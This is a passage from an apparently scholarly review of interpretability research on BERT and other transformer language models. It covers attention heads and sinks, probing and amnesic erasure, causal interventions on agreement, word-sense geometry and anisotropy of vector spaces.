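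Kovaleva and colleagues also looked for heads that link a word to the participants in the situation it describes. They used 473 short sentences in which the linked words were at least two tokens apart, so attending to neighbours would not be enough. In the original BERT, two of the 144 heads stood out. In "He was becoming agitated", both gave "he" a high weight when processing "agitated".

Kovaleva and colleagues disabled a head by setting its attention weight on every token to 1/L, where L is the length of the input, so that it averaged the values. Disabling either of these two heads did not lower accuracy on any of the tasks. The adapted models apparently did not need these heads' semantic links, at least while all the other heads were working.

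In every task, disabling some heads improved the score, by up to 1.2 points for a single head. Disabling the whole first layer added 3.2 points on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. These gains are probably inflated, because RTE was the smallest dataset and the best of many changes will often look good by chance. The absence of large losses is harder to dismiss, and suggests that the heads are largely redundant.

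In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019), Michel, Levy and Neubig removed many attention heads at once. They ranked the heads by an estimate of how much the model's loss would change without each one, and could prune about 40% of the heads in a fine-tuned BERT with no noticeable drop in performance. Some layers in their models worked almost as well with a single head.

A head may contribute to a task even if removing it doesn't hurt performance, because another head may do the same work. The effect of removing a head also depends on the task, since a model can often judge whether a film review is positive without knowing what the object of each verb is. On RTE and a test of sentence similarity, Kovaleva and colleagues found that the models relied on the same two heads, which gave high weights to words that appeared in both sentences. Comparing the sentences word by word apparently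 worked well for both tasks.

There is also evidence that heads with a recognisable function matter more than others. Clark and colleagues report that Elena Voita and others pruned heads from a translation model and found that the important ones left tended to be those whose behaviour they had identified. Clark and colleagues add that there may be little to explain about some of the other heads.

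### Whether attention explains a prediction

Researchers often presented attention weights as explanations. If a model classified a review as negative and gave "dull" the highest weight, they took "dull" to be the reason. Jain and Wallace (2019) challenged this practice in *Attention is not Explanation*, using recurrent classifiers with an attention layer. They found that the weights often correlated poorly with other measures of a word's importance, and that for many inputs, very different weights left the prediction almost unchanged.

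A head's output is a sum of value vectors multiplied by their attention weights, so if two words have the same value vector, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 produce the same output as 0.1 and 0.9. Value vectors inside the network also contain information from the rest of the sentence, so a high weight on the position of "dull" is not necessarily a high weight on the word itself.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights separately for each input, although a model learns its attention together with its other parts. They trained complete models to make the same predictions with different attention, which was harder on some datasets than on others. They also put fixed attention weights from the original and new models into a simpler classifier that processed each word without its context. The original model's weights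 helped this classifier more, so they contained information about which words mattered.

The dispute is partly about what an explanation has to do. The existence of alternative attention weights is a problem if an explanation must identify the only possible cause of a prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that it is less of a problem if an explanation only has to give a plausible account of how the model might have reached its answer. Clark and colleagues instead took the weights as evidence of what BERT had learned, and considered a head that tracks direct objects an important finding even if a later task does not always use it. Jain and Wallace's objection does not refute their claim, but the claim concerns only what attention encodes.

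### Separators and attention sinks

BERT's attention goes most often to separator markers, which have no obvious linguistic function. One marker ends the input, and another separates two passages. In Clark and colleagues' sample from Wikipedia, these two tokens received over half of the attention in layers 6 to 10. Most inputs were 128 tokens long, so uniform attention would have given the two tokens about 1/64. Earlier layers attended more to the marker at the start of the input, and the last layers attended more to full stops and commas.

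Clark and colleagues proposed that attending to a separator is a way of doing nothing. In the head that links objects to verbs, words other than nouns mostly attended to the separator. Gradients showed that, from layer 5 upwards, small changes in the attention to separators would hardly affect BERT's predictions. If the separators were instead collecting information about the whole passage for other heads to use, their own attention should be spread across the passage, but over 90% of it went to the separators themselves.

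*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) showed why a large weight can have so little effect. Word j contributes the product αᵢⱼvⱼ to the output, so the size of its contribution depends on the length of the value vector vⱼ as well as the weight αᵢⱼ. For example, a separator with a weight of 0.8 and a value vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.08, while a noun with a weight of 0.2 and a value vector of length 2 contributes one of length 0.4, five times as long. Kobayashi and colleagues measured these products in BERT and found that the special markers contributed little, far less than their attention weights alone had suggested.

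In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) later reported the same behaviour in decoders, where many heads give a large share of their attention to the first few tokens, whatever those tokens are. They called these tokens attention sinks. Engineers had tried to save memory on very long texts by keeping only the most recent tokens, but the models' predictions collapsed once the first tokens were gone. Also keeping the first four tokens largely solved the problem.

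Their explanation resembles Clark and colleagues' account of the separators. A head's weights must add up to 1 even if no word is relevant, so the surplus has to go somewhere, and in a decoder the first token is available to every later one. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested this by replacing the usual formula with one whose weights need not add up to 1. Sinks then did not form in models of up to a billion parameters.

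In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) asked how a sink might be useful. Each layer mixes information between words, and too much mixing over many layers would make their vectors hard to tell apart. A head that attends to a sink adds little to a word's vector, which helps keep the vectors distinct.

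## The difference between encoded and used information

Disabling some of BERT's attention heads had shown that a component can track a relation that a task does not need. Similarly, a probe may be able to read a property from BERT's vectors, but the model uses that property only if its predictions depend on it.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that a network can encode information that doesn't help with its task. They trained small networks, simpler than BERT, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For one version of the task, they kept only pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, so encoding tense could not help. They then probed the networks for tense using a separate set of sentences in which it varied. On one recurrent network, the probe was right 82.8% of the time, against 50%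 for guessing. It scored 82.9% when the same network was trained on the same number of pairs with mixed tenses.

Much of this information came from the static GloVe vectors that the networks started with. With random starting vectors, the probe's accuracy fell to about 63%, but it was again nearly the same whether or not the tense had varied in training. The clearest case was an artificial task in which the network received two strings of letters and had to decide whether they began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted a "c" at a random later position in half of the strings. It did not affect the answer, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. Networks with shorter vectors kept less of this useless information, which suggests that a large network may encode a property simply because it has room.

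### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar and colleagues erased properties from BERT's vectors and measured how much worse it predicted words. They used iterative nullspace projection, which *Null It Out* (2020) developed to hide attributes such as gender from classifiers.

The procedure starts with an ordinary linear classifier, say one that separates nouns from other words. It computes a score w · h, where h is the word's vector and w is a direction in the space, scaled to length 1. Subtracting the part of h that lies along w leaves

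h′ = h − (w · h) w

If w is (0.6, 0.8) and h is (2, 1), the score is 2 and the new vector is (0.8, −0.6), whose score is 0. Every word now gets a score of 0, so this classifier can no longer distinguish between them. The new vectors are all in the classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors that it scores 0.

One projection is rarely enough, because other directions may still partly separate nouns from the rest. The researcher trains a new classifier on the projected vectors, removes its direction too, and repeats this until a new classifier does barely better than always guessing the most common label. A property with several labels has one direction per label, so with 12 parts of speech, each round removes 12 directions.

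Removing directions can harm BERT whatever they encode, so Elazar and colleagues also removed equally many random directions. Only damage beyond that counts as evidence that BERT used the property. These are their results for the last layer of the smaller BERT. The words to predict were masked, as in BERT's training, and before any removal BERT predicted about 57% of them correctly:

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Words predicted after removal (%) | After random removal (%) |
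|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 71.2 | all | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Parts of speech, 45 tags | 78.3 | 675 | 6.0 | 24.7 |
| Parts of speech, 12 tags | 84.4 | 240 | 33.3 | 54.6 |
| Types of named entity | 90.7 | 95 | 48.4 | 56.9 |
| Starts of phrases | 85.5 | 35 | 56.9 | 57.5 |
| Ends of phrases | 83.2 | 52 | 56.2 | 57.3 |

There is good evidence that BERT used part-of-speech information. With 12 tags, removing this information lowered accuracy by about 24 points, while random removal lowered it by only two or three. Accuracy fell most on grammatical words, from 82% to 17% on determiners such as "the" and from 78% to 4% on conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. In some sentences BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final". The larger drop for grammatical words makes sense, since knowing that a blank needs a conjunction leaves few candidates, whereas knowing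 that it needs a noun leaves thousands.

The masked experiment is uninformative about dependency labels, which name a word's relation to its head, because the procedure removed every dimension before the classifiers failed. Elazar and colleagues based their conclusion that BERT uses this information mainly on a version in which BERT could see the words it had to predict. In that version, accuracy fell from 94% to 7% after the procedure removed 738 of the 768 dimensions, but removing that many at random lowered it to 12%. The five-point difference is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion.

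Phrase boundaries are the best example of information that a probe can find but the prediction step hardly needs. A probe identified the starts of phrases with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer. Yet removing the boundaries slightly improved BERT's predictions when the words were not masked. BERT may already have used this information in earlier layers. When words were masked, removing the starts of phrases harmed predictions most in layers 5 and 7.

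Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from removing the property (0.085, on a scale from −1 to 1). Six properties are too few to show that the two are unrelated, and the procedure removed very different numbers of directions for each property, so the individual cases are more persuasive than the correlation.

### Pushing a vector across a clause boundary

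Erasure shows that BERT needs some information, but not that it uses the information as grammar requires. Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues tested this in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) by changing a property instead of deleting it. In "The skater the officers love ___ happy", the blank lies outside the relative clause "the officers love", so the verb must agree with "skater". If BERT treated the blank as inside the clause, it should favour "are", to agree with "officers".

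They first used the method from *Null It Out* to find eight directions that separate words inside relative clauses from words outside them. The training sentences included pairs like "My cousin that liked the book hated movies" and "My cousin liked the book and hated movies", where "liked the book" is inside a relative clause only in the first sentence. All the verbs were in the past tense, which generally doesn't show number, so the directions were unlikely to encode number directly.

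A word's vector h is the sum of a part h_N that these directions don't affect and its parts along the eight directions. If each direction w has length 1 and points towards the "inside" end, the two altered vectors are

h⁺ = h_N + α Σ |w · h| w

h⁻ = h_N − α Σ |w · h| w

The first places the word inside a relative clause, the second outside, and α sets the strength of the change. With the value that Ravfogel and colleagues chose, α = 4, a component of −0.5 becomes 2 in h⁺ and −2 in h⁻. They replaced the vector at the blank in one layer, let the later layers run as usual, and computed the share of probability that went to the wrong verb:

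P(error) = P(wrong verb) / (P(wrong verb) + P(right verb))

When the two nouns differed in number, the smaller BERT's error probability was 8% before the intervention. Pushing the blank "inside" the clause in layer 7 raised that probability by 14 percentage points. Pushing the blank further "outside" lowered it by at most two points, but there was little room for improvement. In the sentences that BERT had originally got wrong, pushing the blank "outside" lowered the error probability by up to 16 points.

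The controls make this result convincing. The interventions had no significant effect when both nouns had the same number, or when the sentence had no relative clause. Changes along random directions did not produce the expected pattern. Directions learned from one type of relative clause also affected sentences with other types, though less strongly, so BERT's encoding of the boundary is at least partly abstract.

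A probe could find the clause boundary in every layer of the smaller BERT, but altering the encoded boundary had the predicted effect only in the middle layers, roughly 5 to 8. Even at its largest, the effect was limited, and BERT still gave the right verb nearly four fifths of the probability on average. BERT may have used other clues to the verb's number, or the eight directions may have captured only part of what it encoded about the boundary.

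### What linear erasure misses and what else it removes

Both methods use linear classifiers to find their directions, but BERT's layers are not linear, so a later layer may be able to recover a property that no linear classifier can find. Elazar and colleagues saw signs of this when they erased parts of speech from one of the first seven layers and no words were masked. Probes again identified the parts of speech in later layers, with a loss of only 6 to 13 points. If erasure does no damage, the model may still be using the property in a form that the method didn't remove. For this reason, Ravfogel and colleagues advise more caution with negative results than with positive ones. *Shielded Representations* (2023) proposes using a neural network instead of a linear classifier to find what to remove.

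Erasure can also remove more than the intended property, because a classifier uses whatever predicts the label, including properties that are only correlated with it, as a word's position in the sentence is with its grammatical function. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the correct labels back and retrained the final prediction step. With the 12 parts of speech, accuracy on masked words rose to 66%, higher than before the removal, but with dependency labels it reached only 20%. The 66% is some evidence that erasing part of speech did not remove too much, but it is not conclusive, because knowing a hidden word's part of speech makes the word easier to guess anyway.

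Repeated projection may also remove more directions than necessary. In experiments on gender, *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single well-chosen projection removed linear information about as well as 35 rounds of the iterative method, while changing the rest of the space less. If Elazar and colleagues had been able to erase dependency labels by removing so few directions, their comparison with random removal would have been much more informative.

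### Probe scores and grammar tests in 32 models

Even if a probe can't show what a model uses, models whose syntax trees are easier for a probe to recover might still do better on grammar. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues tested this in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) on 32 models with up to eight billion weights: 21 decoders, seven encoders and four models that combine an encoder with a decoder. The models included RoBERTa but not BERT.

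They trained three syntactic probes on each model. One was Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, and another was a variant that rotates the space and rescales its dimensions. The third predicted each word's head in the tree. For each type of probe, they chose the layer that did best on news text and applied the probe to the acceptable sentences in BLiMP, the collection of minimal pairs. They then tested whether the probe's score predicted the model's accuracy on the pairs:

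BLiMP accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × (syntactic probe's score) + β₂ × (control probe's score) + error

They fitted this equation with and without the control probe, which predicted how far apart two words of the same part of speech are in the static GloVe vectors. The control probe was meant to measure the general quality of a model's vectors without measuring syntax, because better vectors could raise both the model's probe scores and its accuracy.

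None of the syntactic probes significantly predicted overall accuracy. These are the results without the control probe, where the last column is the share of the variation between models that the probe explains, adjusted for chance (and therefore sometimes negative):

| Probe | β₁ | p-value | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Rotated and rescaled | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
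| Head word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |

Agarwal and colleagues also divided BLiMP into 13 phenomena. The only significant relation was between two of the probes and the agreement of pronouns such as "themselves" with the words they refer to. They found none for subject-verb agreement, where one would most expect it. They suspect that the pronoun result is a coincidence, because the control probe, which does not measure syntax, also predicted one phenomenon, irregular word forms.

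For four of BLiMP's hardest sets of sentences, the researchers then checked whether the structural probe had found the one edge that matters most, such as the link between subject and verb. They counted a match if the probe and the model were both right or both wrong about a sentence pair. In three of the four sets, the match rate for most models was between 40% and 60%, about what chance would produce.

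They also compared sentences within each model. If accessible trees help a model pick the grammatical sentence, the probe should recover more of the tree in sentences where the model chooses correctly. At least five models showed this difference at a significant level in only eight of BLiMP's 67 sets.

These results are a serious problem for treating a probe's score as a measure of grammatical ability, but they are weaker evidence that syntax trees play no part in the models' behaviour. With only 32 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.35 to be statistically significant. The structural probe's was about 0.28, so the analysis could have missed a modest relation. The models also differ in size, design and training data, all of which may affect their BLiMP accuracy.

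More importantly, a property can be essential in every model without explaining the differences between models. If every model encodes enough of the tree to choose the right verb, a higher probe score may only mean that a linear map fits that model's vectors better. The comparisons within models partly answer this objection, but they are still correlations. Agarwal and colleagues made no interventions, reasoning that they had found no correlation whose cause they could investigate. But interventions can reveal an effect even where probe scores are uninformative. In Ravfogel and colleagues' experiment, probes did well in all layers, but interventions had an effect in only some of them.

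Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Tucker and others in which changing the information identified by a probe affected model behaviour in predictable ways, but not consistently across models or probes.

### From probes to mechanisms

Researchers have since moved away from probing. Graichen and colleagues counted 27 probing studies of BERT-like models in 2022 and 11 in 2023, and suggest that awareness of the method's limits contributed to the fall. Research on syntax in language models also peaked in 2022, so part of the fall has other causes. The newer work is often called mechanistic, because it tries to identify the components that produce a behaviour. The 140 mechanistic papers in their review use over 80 different methods.

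Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, traced subject-verb agreement through Gemma 2B, a decoder from Google with about two billion weights. They used activation patching, which compares two runs of a model on inputs that differ in one respect, such as whether the subject is "executive" or "executives". The researcher copies the output of one component from the singular run into the plural run and checks whether "has" becomes more likely relative to "have". If it does, that component carries information about the subject's number.

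In English, the largest effect at the position before the verb came from a single attention head in layer 13. Its output lies mostly along one direction, with singular subjects at one end and plural subjects at the other. A small set of neurons (units in the networks that follow the attention heads) responds to this signal. The most influential neuron promotes "are" and "were" when its value is positive, and "is", "has" and "was" when its value is negative.

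This head spreads its attention broadly instead of focusing on the subject. By the middle layers, words between the subject and the verb already carry information about the subject, so the head may not need to attend to the subject directly. BERT may do something similar, but Gemma's mechanism does not establish that it does.

The same head had the same role in Spanish. When Ferrando and Costa-jussà added the direction they had found in English to the head's output, the model switched from singular to plural verbs in Spanish sentences. Subtracting it had the opposite effect. The other words among the model's top predictions mostly stayed the same. This is much stronger evidence of use than a probe could provide, because they predicted the effect of a specific change and then observed it. They found similar heads in two other Gemma models, but in the next-generation one, the English direction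 fully reversed the model's preference only for plural subjects. They tested no other model family.

Later work extended the comparison. Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, patched the attention heads of decoders from five families, including Llama and Qwen, in 29 languages. They scored each head by how much of the preference for the right verb ending it restored:

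recovery = (D_patched − D_wrong) / (D_right − D_wrong)

D is the model's score for the right ending minus its score for the competing one. D_right comes from the run with the right pronoun, D_wrong from the run with the wrong one, and D_patched from the wrong-pronoun run after patching. If these are 4, −4 and −2, patching the head has restored a quarter of the preference.

In languages whose verbs change with the subject, the important heads tended to be in the same places. Languages without such changes were less similar by a related measure. English was in between, but resembled the first group more in the third person singular, where its verbs do change ("I speak", "she speaks"). This suggests that the models partly reuse the same heads for agreement across languages. Gidi and colleagues cite studies from 2024 and 2025 that found components specific to single languages, and interventions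 that did not work equally well across languages.

Gidi and colleagues also gave up realism for control. They had the models complete conjugation exercises of the form "Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: she", and analysed only the examples that the models got right. The heads they found may not be the ones that determine the verb's form in an ordinary sentence with several nouns before it.

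## Word senses, context and anisotropy in the vector space

BERT gives "bank" one vector in a sentence about money and a different one in a sentence about a river. If the difference reflects the word's meaning, occurrences with the same sense should be close together and occurrences with different senses further apart. Researchers usually measure closeness by the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

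cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. It agrees fairly well with people's ratings of word similarity for static vectors such as GloVe's, but is much harder to interpret for contextual vectors.

### Clusters of senses

Coenen and colleagues collected 1,000 Wikipedia sentences containing the word "die", computed the smaller BERT's vector for the word in each sentence, and plotted the vectors in two dimensions. Three meanings of the word formed clearly separate clusters. Within one cluster, the vectors were arranged roughly by how many people died.

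Because a plot that reduces 768 dimensions to two can mislead, "Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT" also tested a simple classifier. For each sense of a word, the classifier averaged the vectors of examples annotators had labelled with that sense, then assigned each new occurrence to the nearest average. Its F1 score was 71.1, compared with 70.1 for the same method on ELMo and 64.8 for always choosing the most frequent sense.

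In *Does BERT Make Any Sense?*, Wiedemann, Remus and colleagues (2019) gave each occurrence of a word the sense of the single nearest labelled example. They tested the larger BERT, ELMo and Flair, which adds context to static word vectors using two character-level networks. On two test sets with plenty of labelled examples, BERT scored 76.1 and 78.6 and ELMo scored 67.6 and 70.7, while always choosing the most frequent sense scored 54.8 and 59.0. When they plotted six senses of "bank", several formed distinct clusters in BERT, while ELMo separated them only slightly and Flair hardly at all.

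The nearest-neighbour method did worse on two other test sets, where the labelled examples came from different kinds of text. On one of them it scored 81.1, while the best earlier system scored 90.6. That system trained a network on BERT's vectors, so the vectors contained more information about word senses than the nearest-neighbour method extracted.

The errors suggest that how close two vectors are also depends on the situation each sentence describes. One error paired two uses of "bank". In the first, a marine told someone to take cover behind a grass bank, and in the second, guns lined a river bank. WordNet, the dictionary that defined the senses, classifies the first as a long ridge and the second as sloping land. People might well confuse these senses too, but the shared military setting probably helped bring the two vectors together.

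Coenen and colleagues tested the influence of context more directly by joining pairs of sentences with "and". Each pair used the same word in different senses, as in "He thereupon went to London" and "He went prone on his stomach". In the last layer, the share of vectors closer to the average for the wrong sense rose from 2.4% to 8.2%. Adding a random sentence had no such effect. BERT's vector for one "went" had apparently taken on some of the meaning of the other, although nothing in the grammar connects them.

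They also trained a matrix, much like the structural probe's, to bring vectors with the same sense closer together. With only 128 dimensions, it classified senses about as accurately as the full vectors (71.2%). But a random matrix of the same size reached 69.6%, so this is weak evidence that BERT represents word senses in a special part of the space.

### Measuring how contextual a vector is

Clusters could mean that BERT has a fixed set of senses for each word and selects one. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) tested this on ELMo, the smaller BERT and GPT-2, using three measures computed for each layer.

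Self-similarity is the average cosine between a word's vectors x₁, …, xₙ in n different sentences:

SelfSim(w) = (1 / (n² − n)) Σⱼ Σₖ≠ⱼ cos(xⱼ, xₖ)

It is 1 if the word has the same vector everywhere, and lower the more the vector depends on context.

Intra-sentence similarity compares the n words of one sentence with the average of their vectors, s̄:

IntraSim(s) = (1/n) Σᵢ cos(s̄, xᵢ)

If self-similarity is low and intra-sentence similarity is high, the model may be adding context simply by making the vectors of all the words in a sentence more alike.

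Maximum explainable variance (MEV) is meant to show how well a single static vector could replace all of a word's contextual ones. Its formula uses the singular values σ₁, σ₂, … of the matrix that contains these vectors:

MEV(w) = σ₁² / Σᵢ σᵢ²

This is the largest share of the vectors' total squared length that lies along a single direction. A static word would score 1.

These numbers are hard to interpret without a baseline. If random pairs of words have an average cosine of 0.99, a self-similarity of 0.95 means that occurrences of the same word are less alike than random words. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted the average for random words, which gives −0.04 in this example. For MEV, he subtracted the value for a random collection of words.

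The correction was essential because the vectors were strongly anisotropic, meaning they tended to point in similar directions. If they had been isotropic, or spread evenly in all directions, the average cosine similarity between random words would have been about 0.

| | ELMo | BERT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of random words | About 0 in the input layer, higher above | Generally rises, but drops in the last layer | About 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, almost 1 in the last |
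| Self-similarity, corrected | Falls in higher layers | Falls in higher layers | Falls to almost 0 |
| Intra-sentence similarity, corrected | Rises in higher layers | Mostly falls, but stays above 0 | Close to 0 in most layers |

Ethayarajh concluded that higher layers produce more context-specific vectors, and that the models do not simply assign one fixed vector to each sense of a word. His best evidence for the second claim is that words such as "the", "of" and "to" had some of the lowest self-similarities, meaning that their vectors varied greatly between contexts. These words occur in all kinds of sentences but have few senses, so their vectors should vary little if each sense had one fixed vector.

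Ethayarajh also reported that the maximum explainable variance (MEV), the share of the variance in a word's contextual vectors that a static vector could explain, averaged less than 5% in every layer of all three models. This figure is hard to reconcile with the definition of MEV. For vectors of equal length, MEV can't be lower than the uncorrected self-similarity, because the direction of their average already accounts for at least that share. In layers 2 to 8 of GPT-2, even random words had an average cosine similarity of about 0.6, yet Ethayarajh gives an uncorrected MEV of around 30%. Perhaps the calculation measured how the vectors vary around their average. If so, the average could still be a decent summary of the word despite the low figure.

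His other results suggest that one static vector per word can work quite well. He reduced each word's vectors from BERT's first layer to their main direction, and the resulting vectors beat GloVe on seven of nine tests of word similarity, analogy and categorisation.

### A shared offset and its removal

Suppose that four words have these vectors:

- bank: (1, 0, 10)
- violin: (0, 1, 10)
- carrot: (−1, 0, 10)
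- Tuesday: (0, −1, 10)

The cosine between "bank" and "violin" is 100/101, or 0.99, because both have the same large third number. Even "bank" and "carrot", whose first numbers are opposite, have a cosine of 0.98. The mean of the four vectors is (0, 0, 10). Subtracting it leaves (1, 0, 0) for "bank" and (0, 1, 0) for "violin", so their cosine falls to 0. The cosine between "bank" and "carrot" falls to −1.

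The shared offset squeezed all the cosines into a narrow range near 1, without erasing the differences between the words or changing their order. Ethayarajh's correction subtracts one number from the average cosine, whereas subtracting the mean changes the vectors themselves. A stronger method, all-but-the-top, subtracts the mean and then removes the few directions in which the vectors vary most. According to *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), Mu and Viswanath, who invented the method, found that in static vectors these directions encode how frequent a word is rather than what it means.

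### Rare words pushed in a common direction

Gao, He and colleagues (2019), in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, traced the offset to the way models learn to predict words. Many models use one table of static word vectors both to represent the input and to score candidates for the output. If h is the network's final vector at some position and w_y is the table's vector for word y, then

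P(y | h) = exp(h · w_y) / Σₗ exp(h · wₗ)

Each training step moves the right word's vector towards h and all the other words' vectors away from it. A rare word is rarely the right one, so training almost always pushes its vector away. If h is (1, 1) at one position and (1, −1) at another, two equal pushes away from them move the vector in the direction (−1, 0). Most words in the vocabulary are rare, and their vectors all move in about the same direction.

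Gao and colleagues proved that the vector of a word that never appears in training can point away from every h exactly when no weighted average of the h vectors is zero. They argued that this condition almost always holds in practice. When they penalized the average cosine between word vectors during training, translation between English and German improved by about one point on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. In *Revisiting Representation Degeneration Problem in Language Modeling*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues later proved that the word vectors can bunch together under certain conditions despite this penalty.

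This convincingly explains why vectors in the static table bunch together, but not why contextual vectors in the middle of a network do too.

### A few dominant dimensions

The cosine is a sum with one term per dimension, so it is possible to calculate how much each dimension contributes:

contribution of dimension i = uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) averaged these contributions over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. They also removed the three dimensions that contributed most and measured how much of the variation in the original cosines the remaining 765 explained.

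| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share from the largest dimension (%) | Share from the largest three (%) | Variation explained without those three (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.51 | 88 | 89 | 5 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.75 | 66 | 95 | 30 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.89 | 76 | 97 | 23 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.98 | 99.6 | 99.7 | 15 |

In BERT's layer 11, cosine similarity therefore depends almost entirely on one of the vector's 768 dimensions. Timkey and van Schijndel called such dimensions "rogue". The values in these dimensions depended heavily on whether a token was a full stop or came first in the input, which has little to do with the meanings of most words.

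The rogue dimensions didn't dominate the models' predictions as they dominated distances between vectors. When Timkey and van Schijndel set these dimensions to zero in the last layer of GPT-2 or XLNet, the predicted probabilities barely changed, so a distance can depend almost entirely on dimensions that the model hardly uses. The mismatch was smaller in BERT.

Subtracting the mean fixes a rogue dimension whose value is large but steady, as in the example of "bank" and "violin". In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, the rogue values also varied a lot, so the cosines still depended on them. Timkey and van Schijndel had more success with standardisation, which also divides each dimension by its standard deviation:

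zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

Here μᵢ and σᵢ are the dimension's mean and standard deviation over a corpus. After standardisation, cosines agreed better with people's similarity ratings in almost every layer of all four models, except the early layers of BERT. The last layers, which had seemed to lose information about word meaning, now matched the ratings about as well as the middle layers.

When Timkey and van Schijndel repeated Ethayarajh's measurements without the five dimensions that contributed most to anisotropy in each layer, the average cosine similarity between random words never exceeded 0.25, and self-similarity was high in every layer. The apparent loss of a word's identity in the highest layers was largely due to a handful of dimensions. Timkey and van Schijndel left the question of how these dimensions arise to other research.

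### Self-attention as a cause

Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, looked for anisotropy in models that Gao and colleagues' explanation should not cover. Models that read and predict single characters or bytes have no large vocabulary of rare words, but they were at least as anisotropic as the other language models. Transformers trained on speech were anisotropic in every layer, and most of those trained on images were anisotropic in at least some layers. Image networks built on convolutions, an older design without attention, were mostly isotropic.

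To find out why, Godey and colleagues examined checkpoints from a BERT model's training. The average query and the average key moved along the same line, in the same direction in the first layers and in opposite directions in the last. The products of queries and keys grew larger, and each head's attention became more concentrated on a few tokens. Godey and colleagues suggest that training favours this concentrated attention and shifts the vectors to produce it.

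A shift in the keys can't have this effect by itself, because adding the same vector to every key changes all of a query's scores by the same amount, which the attention formula cancels out. A large average query can concentrate attention by magnifying existing differences between keys, but it favours the same tokens for every word. This would suit attention sinks better than heads that link particular words.

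The evidence for the cause is also indirect. The drift and the sharper attention developed together, which doesn't show that one produced the other. Some of the image transformers were nearly isotropic, and in two speech models the anisotropy did not correspond to the size of the shared offset. An earlier version, *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* (2023), concluded more cautiously that anisotropy "may be" inherent to self-attention.

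Self-attention may encourage anisotropy, but it does not guarantee it. Machina and Mercer (2024), in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, found isotropic vectors in the large models of the Pythia family, a set of transformer decoders that researchers use to study training. Anisotropy can also arise without attention. *Lost in State Space* (2026) reports an average cosine of 0.9999 for the internal states of Mamba-130M, a language model that carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention.

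### Isotropy within clusters and by other measures

A set of vectors can be anisotropic as a whole while each part of it is spread evenly around its own centre. *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space* (2021) argued that this is true of models such as BERT, whose vectors form isolated clusters and low-dimensional surfaces. *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space* (2021) checked this by dividing the vectors into clusters and subtracting each cluster's mean. The vectors of BERT and RoBERTa became almost isotropic, but those of GPT-2 did not. This contradicted the first paper's result for GPT-2, and the second paper suggested that the first's use of cosine similarity to measure isotropy might explain the difference.

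The choice of measure matters a great deal. *IsoScore* (2021) ignores the vectors' shared offset and measures how evenly their variation is spread over the available dimensions. If λ₁, …, λₙ are the variances along the n principal components (perpendicular directions chosen to capture as much of the variation as possible, one after another), the steps of its algorithm reduce to

IsoScore = ((Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ² − 1) / (n − 1)

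The score is 1 if all the variances are equal and 0 if all the variation lies along one line. In the example of "bank" and "violin", the variances are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the score is (1 / 0.5 − 1) / 2 = 0.5. Subtracting the mean changes the cosine between the two words from 0.99 to 0 but doesn't change the score.

Vectors can also look isotropic by average cosine but not by IsoScore. If half of the vectors are (1, 0, 0) and half are (−1, 0, 0), random pairs have an average cosine of 0, which looks isotropic, but the IsoScore is 0, which indicates anisotropy. A claim that a model is anisotropic is therefore incomplete without the measure used. Ethayarajh's results show that the vectors share a direction, but not how many dimensions they use.

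### Whether anisotropy does harm

BERT and GPT-2 performed well despite their anisotropy, so it can't be very damaging in general. Some researchers still found that reducing it helped. *A Contrastive Framework for Neural Text Generation* (2022) attributed the dull, repetitive text that language models sometimes produce to anisotropy, and reported much better text after changing the training to spread the vectors out. But the paper also introduced a new way of choosing each word, so the improvement didn't come from spreading the vectors alone.

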